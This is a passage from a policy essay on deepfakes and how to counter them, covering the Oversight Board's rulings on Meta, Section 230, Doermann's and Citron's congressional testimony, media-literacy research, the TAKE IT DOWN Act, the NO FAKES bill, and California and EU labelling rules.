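Mansour noted that some earlier recommendations had stayed under assessment for more than two years. More frequent high-risk labels would probably have helped most with the Haifa video, so that recommendation is a bad one to delay. Labels that only disclose AI use are likely to become less useful. Aswad, Carozza and two other co-chairs of the Board write in their open letter, *Deceptive AI on Social Media During Conflicts is a Growing Threat*, that they expect AI to have touched almost everything on social media before long.

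The Board was harsher in September, when it ordered Meta to remove the councillor video and another that mocked a young Muslim campaigner. It called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and made nine more recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). In the councillor's case, the majority wanted Meta to do more to limit the spread of deceptive AI content and to increase the penalties for accounts that repeatedly share it.

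### Advertising and legal responsibility

Doermann told the House Oversight Committee in 2023 that platforms do too little about fakes because clicks sell advertising. If a fake is legal and nobody can hold the company responsible, he said, "it makes it very difficult to convince them to do anything". He wanted a business model that would make companies want to take fakes down.

The Haifa case supports him to some extent. The page that posted the video had 161,000 followers and was eligible to earn money through Stars, a Meta scheme in which viewers pay creators. Meta investigated the page only after the Oversight Board asked about it, and then disabled three accounts for breaking its rules. But YouTube deleted the Pelosi video although no law required it to, so companies care about more than clicks. They could also stop paying pages that post deceptive fakes, without removing anyone's speech.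 That would discourage people who do it for money, though not a hostile government or a vengeful former partner.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main reason American platforms are hard to hold responsible. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. The victim of a libellous letter can sue a newspaper that prints it, but if the letter is posted on Facebook, the victim can generally sue only the writer, who may be anonymous or abroad. The immunity has exceptions, such as federal criminal law, and Congress has separately required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images on request. But Citron told the House Intelligence Committee that courts had read the immunity broadly enough to protect even sites that encouraged people to post nude pictures of former partners.

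Citron proposed to keep the immunity only for services that engage in "reasonable content moderation practices". Courts would judge a platform's practices as a whole, so it would not lose the immunity over one wrong decision. Representative Devin Nunes objected that everything would depend on the meaning of "reasonable". Citron answered that courts decide what is reasonable all the time in negligence cases.

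Citron's amendment would do less than it might appear to, because a platform that lost its immunity would be liable only if a post broke some other law. American law protects many falsehoods, as Citron pointed out. A public official who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The amendment would help a private person defamed by a deepfake much more than it would have helped viewers of the Haifa video, which defamed no one in particular.

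Doermann's position on Citron's amendment is unclear. Representative Peter Welch asked the 2019 witnesses whether platforms should again have an editorial function and a duty of care, as publishers do. Doermann replied that "the horse has sort of left the gate" and doubted that anyone could bring the editorial model back. Welch then asked him about Citron's amendment, but she interrupted to say that she did not want to treat platforms as publishers, and Doermann never answered. His doubt about the editorial model is therefore not evidence that he opposed her plan. His 2023 complaint that nobody could hold the companies responsible fits her plan fairly well, though he did not mention Section 230.

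### Satire, bias and the Pelosi video

Citron thought platforms should have removed the Pelosi video. Her default rule was that a company should take down a video once it discovers that the video misrepresents what somebody did or said, unless it is satire or parody. Representative Jim Himes called this one of the scarier things he had heard that morning. He saw a great difference between Russia posting such a video and Mad magazine doing so, and he said politicians like him "richly deserve" to be satirised.

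Citron's exception for satire partly resolves this. She defended Facebook's decision to leave up a deepfake in which Mark Zuckerberg boasted of controlling the future, because its makers were commenting on Facebook's own rules. The Pelosi video is harder to judge because one person could share it as a joke and another as evidence that she was drunk. The file is the same in both cases, so neither a detector nor a signature can distinguish the two uses.

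Nunes worried about who would decide what to remove. He did not mind platforms removing the Pelosi video, but he said, without giving figures, that similar videos of Republicans stayed up and that "it is all in who is building the filter". Jack Clark suggested open technical standards that outside scientists could audit. These could settle whether somebody had slowed a video, but not whether it was a fair joke. Even after a full investigation, the Oversight Board disagreed about the councillor's deepfake, which the majority considered hate speech and a minority considered political speech. Members also disagreed about what Meta should have done if it were only misinformation, with some favouring a high-risk label, some the ordinary AI label and some removal. Reviewers with a few minutes per post will be less consistent than the board, and both parties will find examples of unfairness.

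For the Pelosi video, the warning Doermann asks for is better than removal. A label saying the video had been slowed would be true whoever posted it, and reviewers would not have to guess the motive. People who wanted the joke could still watch it. Some viewers would still think less of Pelosi, if they reacted as Clark and Lewandowsky's participants did, but a powerful politician can reasonably be asked to accept that. Ayyub could not reasonably have been asked to accept the harm from her video, and a label would have helped her little.

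## Public education and legislation

In a written statement to Congress in 2023, Doermann listed public education first among his remedies. He called awareness and digital literacy programmes vital and suggested that schools teach critical thinking and media literacy, the skill of judging the source, context and reliability of media before believing or sharing it. He also asked for legislation, including stronger consent laws to stop people putting someone's face or voice in a deepfake without permission.

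### A button on every post

Doermann thinks that people who share fakes are part of the problem. In 2019 he told the House Intelligence Committee that they didn't realize this. By 2023 he was more critical, saying that you would hope people would take it upon themselves not to spread fakes, "but we find that that is not the case".

Some public education has to be about behaviour. Boys at a New Jersey high school had recently used AI to make pornographic images of female classmates, and Doermann told the House Oversight Committee that he understood some parents had said "boys will be boys". He complained that the country had no culture in which such things were unacceptable. Lessons in spotting fake images would not have helped, since the boys knew theirs were fake.

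Doermann proposed giving people who want to know what is real a way to verify or report any item that fails what he called a "sniff test". He wanted every post to have a button that would gather evidence about the item, including whether any organisation had vetted it. The process would not need to be fully automatic.

Doermann gave the example of the photograph of the Maryland tornado, which he had doubted until he ran a reverse image search (a search for other copies of a picture online). He said that not everybody would think to do that, and that he had relatives who see something and just want to share it.

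The story supports checking but gives little support to the sniff test, because the picture he found suspicious was genuine. People would also have little reason to press the button for a fake that looks ordinary.

Representative Denny Heck said that a member of his family had posted a false claim about congressional pensions without checking Snopes, a fact-checking site that would have refuted it. He added that people with a political agenda would attack Snopes anyway. In response, Doermann proposed attaching the information to the post in advance. That helps people who don't bother to search, but it does less for those who distrust the fact-checker, as Martel and Rand found with warning labels.

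### Spotting flaws and checking sources

Sam Gregory of WITNESS told the same 2023 hearing that it was unreasonable to expect people to spot realistic deepfakes. In his written testimony to the House Oversight Committee, he said that tips such as looking for six-fingered hands or faces that don't blink are temporary, because each relies on a flaw that developers will fix. He also cited research showing that people cannot accurately identify cloned speech and are bad at spotting swapped faces. A later test by Liu and colleagues supports his view, since AI specialists did no better in it than students.

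Doermann was not quite consistent about what literacy programmes would achieve. In his written statement, he said they would help people "recognize deepfakes". When he spoke, he said they would help people learn that deepfakes exist and avoid spreading them. The spoken version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on people being able to spot deepfakes by eye.

Checking sources doesn't go out of date in the same way. In 2019 Doermann mentioned a very realistic video of a plane flying upside down, and said that people would need other sources to confirm that such a thing had happened. Clint Watts pointed out that the FBI Academy and the intelligence agencies already teach an unclassified method for evaluating sources, which the government could repackage for the public. It includes simple questions, such as who the author is and where the outlet is based. Watts was most worried about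 older people who had come to social media late. Doermann's university, the University at Buffalo, has since worked on tools for older adults and children, according to its article *UB AI expert David Doermann testifies before Congress on threat of deepfakes* (2023).

A reverse image search finds nothing useful for a deepfake made this morning, or for genuine footage from the only witness to an event. Adam Schiff, who chaired the 2019 hearing, described a fake recording of a politician discussing a bribe by phone. The politician could not disprove it with an alibi, because the call might have happened at any time. Doermann agreed that in some cases there would be "nothing definitive" either way. The right lesson for such cases is to wait before sharing, which is harder to teach than how to run a search.

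### Discernment and distrust

Schiff also asked how to teach young people about fakes without encouraging them to distrust everything. Danielle Citron wanted people to be "skeptical without being nihilistic", and thought lessons about deepfakes should also explain how wrongdoers use them as an excuse.

A literacy course can seem to work when it only makes people more suspicious. Suppose that people believe 50 per cent of fakes and 80 per cent of genuine items before the course, and 30 and 60 per cent afterwards. They believe fewer fakes, but the gap is still 30 points, so they are no better at telling the two apart. If 50 of every 1,000 items they see are fake, the course stops them believing 10 fakes but makes them disbelieve another 190 genuine items. This is a poor result, and the added suspicion helps anyone who wants to dismiss a real recording.

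A useful trial has to test people on both real and AI-made images. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) did so in *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes*, an experiment with 1,200 Americans that compared five kinds of training: written tips on the common signs of AI-made images, visual demonstrations of those signs, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI makes the images. Training improved people's ability to discern deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real images. This is encouraging, but the tips and demonstrations taught people to look for visible flaws, so Gregory would expect the benefit to fade as image generators improve.

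*Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment closer to Doermann's proposal for schools, with 13,500 students in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. Students who took a four-month course, mainly about health misinformation, became better at telling true claims from false ones. The improvement persisted four months later and extended to political claims, which the course had not concentrated on. Their parents improved too. The trial did not test deepfakes, but it suggests that long courses can teach judgement that carries over to new subjects. Few schools will find four months for such a course, and it does not reach adults without children at school.

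### Kinds of law

Legislators can ban harmful uses of synthetic media, such as fake sexual images. They can also give people rights over their own face and voice, require makers to disclose that an item is synthetic, or require platforms to remove it. Doermann supported consent laws, which fall under rights over face and voice, and a ban on AI-generated sexual images of children. When Representative Tim Burchett asked whether such images should be illegal even if the child isn't real, he answered "Absolutely". He called the technology a genie that was out of the bottle, and for that reason thought legislation was the best approach.

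Doermann also wanted "comprehensive laws", because a deepfake can show somebody in a compromising situation that isn't sexual. He did not say what these laws should contain, and he reminded the committee that he was not a legal scholar.

A comprehensive law is the hardest kind to write in the United States because the First Amendment protects many lies. Citron explained in 2019 that the Supreme Court had held this in *United States v. Alvarez*. The government can punish falsehoods that cause certain recognised kinds of harm, such as defamation or fraud, but it can't ban deepfakes merely for being false. Citron was helping to draft a narrow law against harmful impersonations, but she expected it to have a modest effect, since victims must find the person responsible and be able to afford to sue.

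### The dispute over disclosure

Doermann objected that malicious creators would ignore a disclosure requirement, since people willing to make fake pornography would also be willing to leave off a label. Timmons replied that Congress should start with people within American jurisdiction and could set civil and criminal penalties for them. Doermann conceded that Congress could set such penalties.

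Timmons was right that a law can be useful even if criminals break it. A missing label is easier to prove than an intention to deceive, so prosecutors would have a simpler case. But they would still have to identify the maker, and Citron acknowledged in 2019 that the United States has no jurisdiction over makers abroad. Watts suggested sanctions against individual hackers and propagandists, to discourage talented people from working for hostile governments. A disclosure rule that only honest people follow could also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with warnings.

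Spencer Overton, a law professor who testified alongside Doermann, said that under the First Amendment, courts accept disclosure requirements much more readily than complete restrictions. This is compatible with Doermann's position, since he was asking whether disclosure would work rather than whether courts would allow it. Courts may still reject some labeling requirements. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes after the maker of a parody campaign advertisement sued. The required label would have filled his whole screen. The judge left in place a requirement for spoken disclosure in audio-only material.

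Labels do very little about sexual deepfakes. Overton quoted Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who had found herself in at least three synthetic sex videos. She wrote that the deeper purpose of such videos was to humiliate women, and a video marked "AI-generated" can still do that. Doermann seems to have agreed. When Representative Eric Burlison suggested warning screens to tell viewers that an image was false, Doermann replied that this material appears on pay sites and among other pornography, where detecting it "is not necessarily the issue".

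Representative Gerry Connolly raised a contrasting hypothetical, in which a caricaturist uses AI to show a politician as the emperor with no clothes, naked in a crown, to make the point that he is empty. Connolly said this was not pornography and that public officials have to put up with a fair amount. A careless ban on fake nudity could make the caricature illegal, while a label would do it no harm. Disclosure is therefore a suitable requirement for the caricature but not an adequate remedy in Jankowicz's case, so the two cases need different kinds of law.

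### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Gregory told the 2023 hearing that no federal law protected women and girls from sexual deepfakes. President Trump signed such a law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on 19 May 2025, and its ban on knowingly publishing real or synthetic intimate images without consent took effect immediately, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* (2026). Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

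The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty. It sent reminders to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X before the deadline, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them. It also warned 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, but told them its letter was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still explaining the complaints process to victims.

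The Act addresses much of the harm Doermann described, but a video can spread widely within the 48 hours allowed for removal. Rana Ayyub's went viral on its first day. The duty to remove identical copies may also not cover cropped or captioned versions, and Meta's matching may have missed the Haifa video for the same reason.

Neither test case fits the Act perfectly. The Act covers a synthetic image only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from a real one. A defendant might therefore argue that a prominent label takes a sexual deepfake outside the law, and the Act leaves this unclear. A cartoon of an emperor clearly falls outside the definition. A photorealistic image of him might meet it, but the criminal ban on fakes of adults excludes matters of public concern, which should protect the caricaturist from prison.

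It may not protect the picture. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves the emperor up, but the Act shields it if it removes the picture in good faith, so a cautious company will probably delete the picture if the politician complains. A formal right of appeal for the person who posted an image would reduce this flaw.

The Act partly achieves the ban on sexual images of children that Doermann wanted, but it protects only identifiable people. If the child is AI-generated, prosecutors have to rely on other laws. The Supreme Court struck down a broad federal ban on such images in 2002, and Congress passed a narrower law the next year that covers obscene ones.

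### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES bill comes closest to the consent laws Doermann requested. It would give people rights over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. The bill would cover much more than sexual images. It is meant to protect victims like the Scottish councillor in the Oversight Board's case, though an American court would first have to decide whether the video was protected political speech.

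Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), the sponsors' summary, describes exclusions for speech that the First Amendment protects and a counter-notice procedure for people who think a platform wrongly removed their work. The emperor would be safer under this bill than under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A labelled sexual deepfake would fare worse, as it should, because what matters is the person's consent. The bill would also override some state laws, so people in states with stronger protection could lose some of it.

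The bill is not law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who had introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, single-handedly blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

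### Marking duties in California and Europe

One of Doermann's objections to disclosure is that it means forcing individuals to mark their content. California's AI Transparency Act avoids this by putting the duties on companies. Amendments signed in October 2025 postponed the act's start and extended it to platforms and camera makers.

| From | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Makers of AI generators with more than 1 million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio; offer users a visible label; provide a free detection tool |
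| 1 January 2027 | Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Show users any standard provenance data; do not knowingly strip it out |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that offer AI generators for download | Do not knowingly offer one that leaves out the required marks |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders | Embed the device's make and model and the time of recording by default, and let users choose |

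The platform rule could matter most, since seven of the eight platforms in The Washington Post's test failed to tell users what a video's credentials showed. The camera rule does not require a name or location, which addresses some of Gregory's concerns about surveillance. Doermann's point about laptops still holds, because a person who downloads an open model can delete the code that adds the mark.

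The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a few months' grace for generators already on the market. Companies that make generators must mark the output in a form that software can read. Those who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, but for obvious satire they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, which is sensible for cases like Connolly's emperor. The disclosure duty exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, so it would not have applied to the New Jersey schoolboys had they lived in Europe.

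For cases like theirs, the EU has amended the AI Act to ban "nudification" apps and AI systems for making sexual images of children, effective 2 December 2026. Minnesota has also banned nudification technology, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July to block the law under the First Amendment. In *nudify*, Masnick (2026) condemns the apps but argues that the Minnesota law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. Banning the apps makes sense even if it can't eliminate every copy of the software, because a teenager is much more likely to use an app he finds in a store than to set up a model at home.
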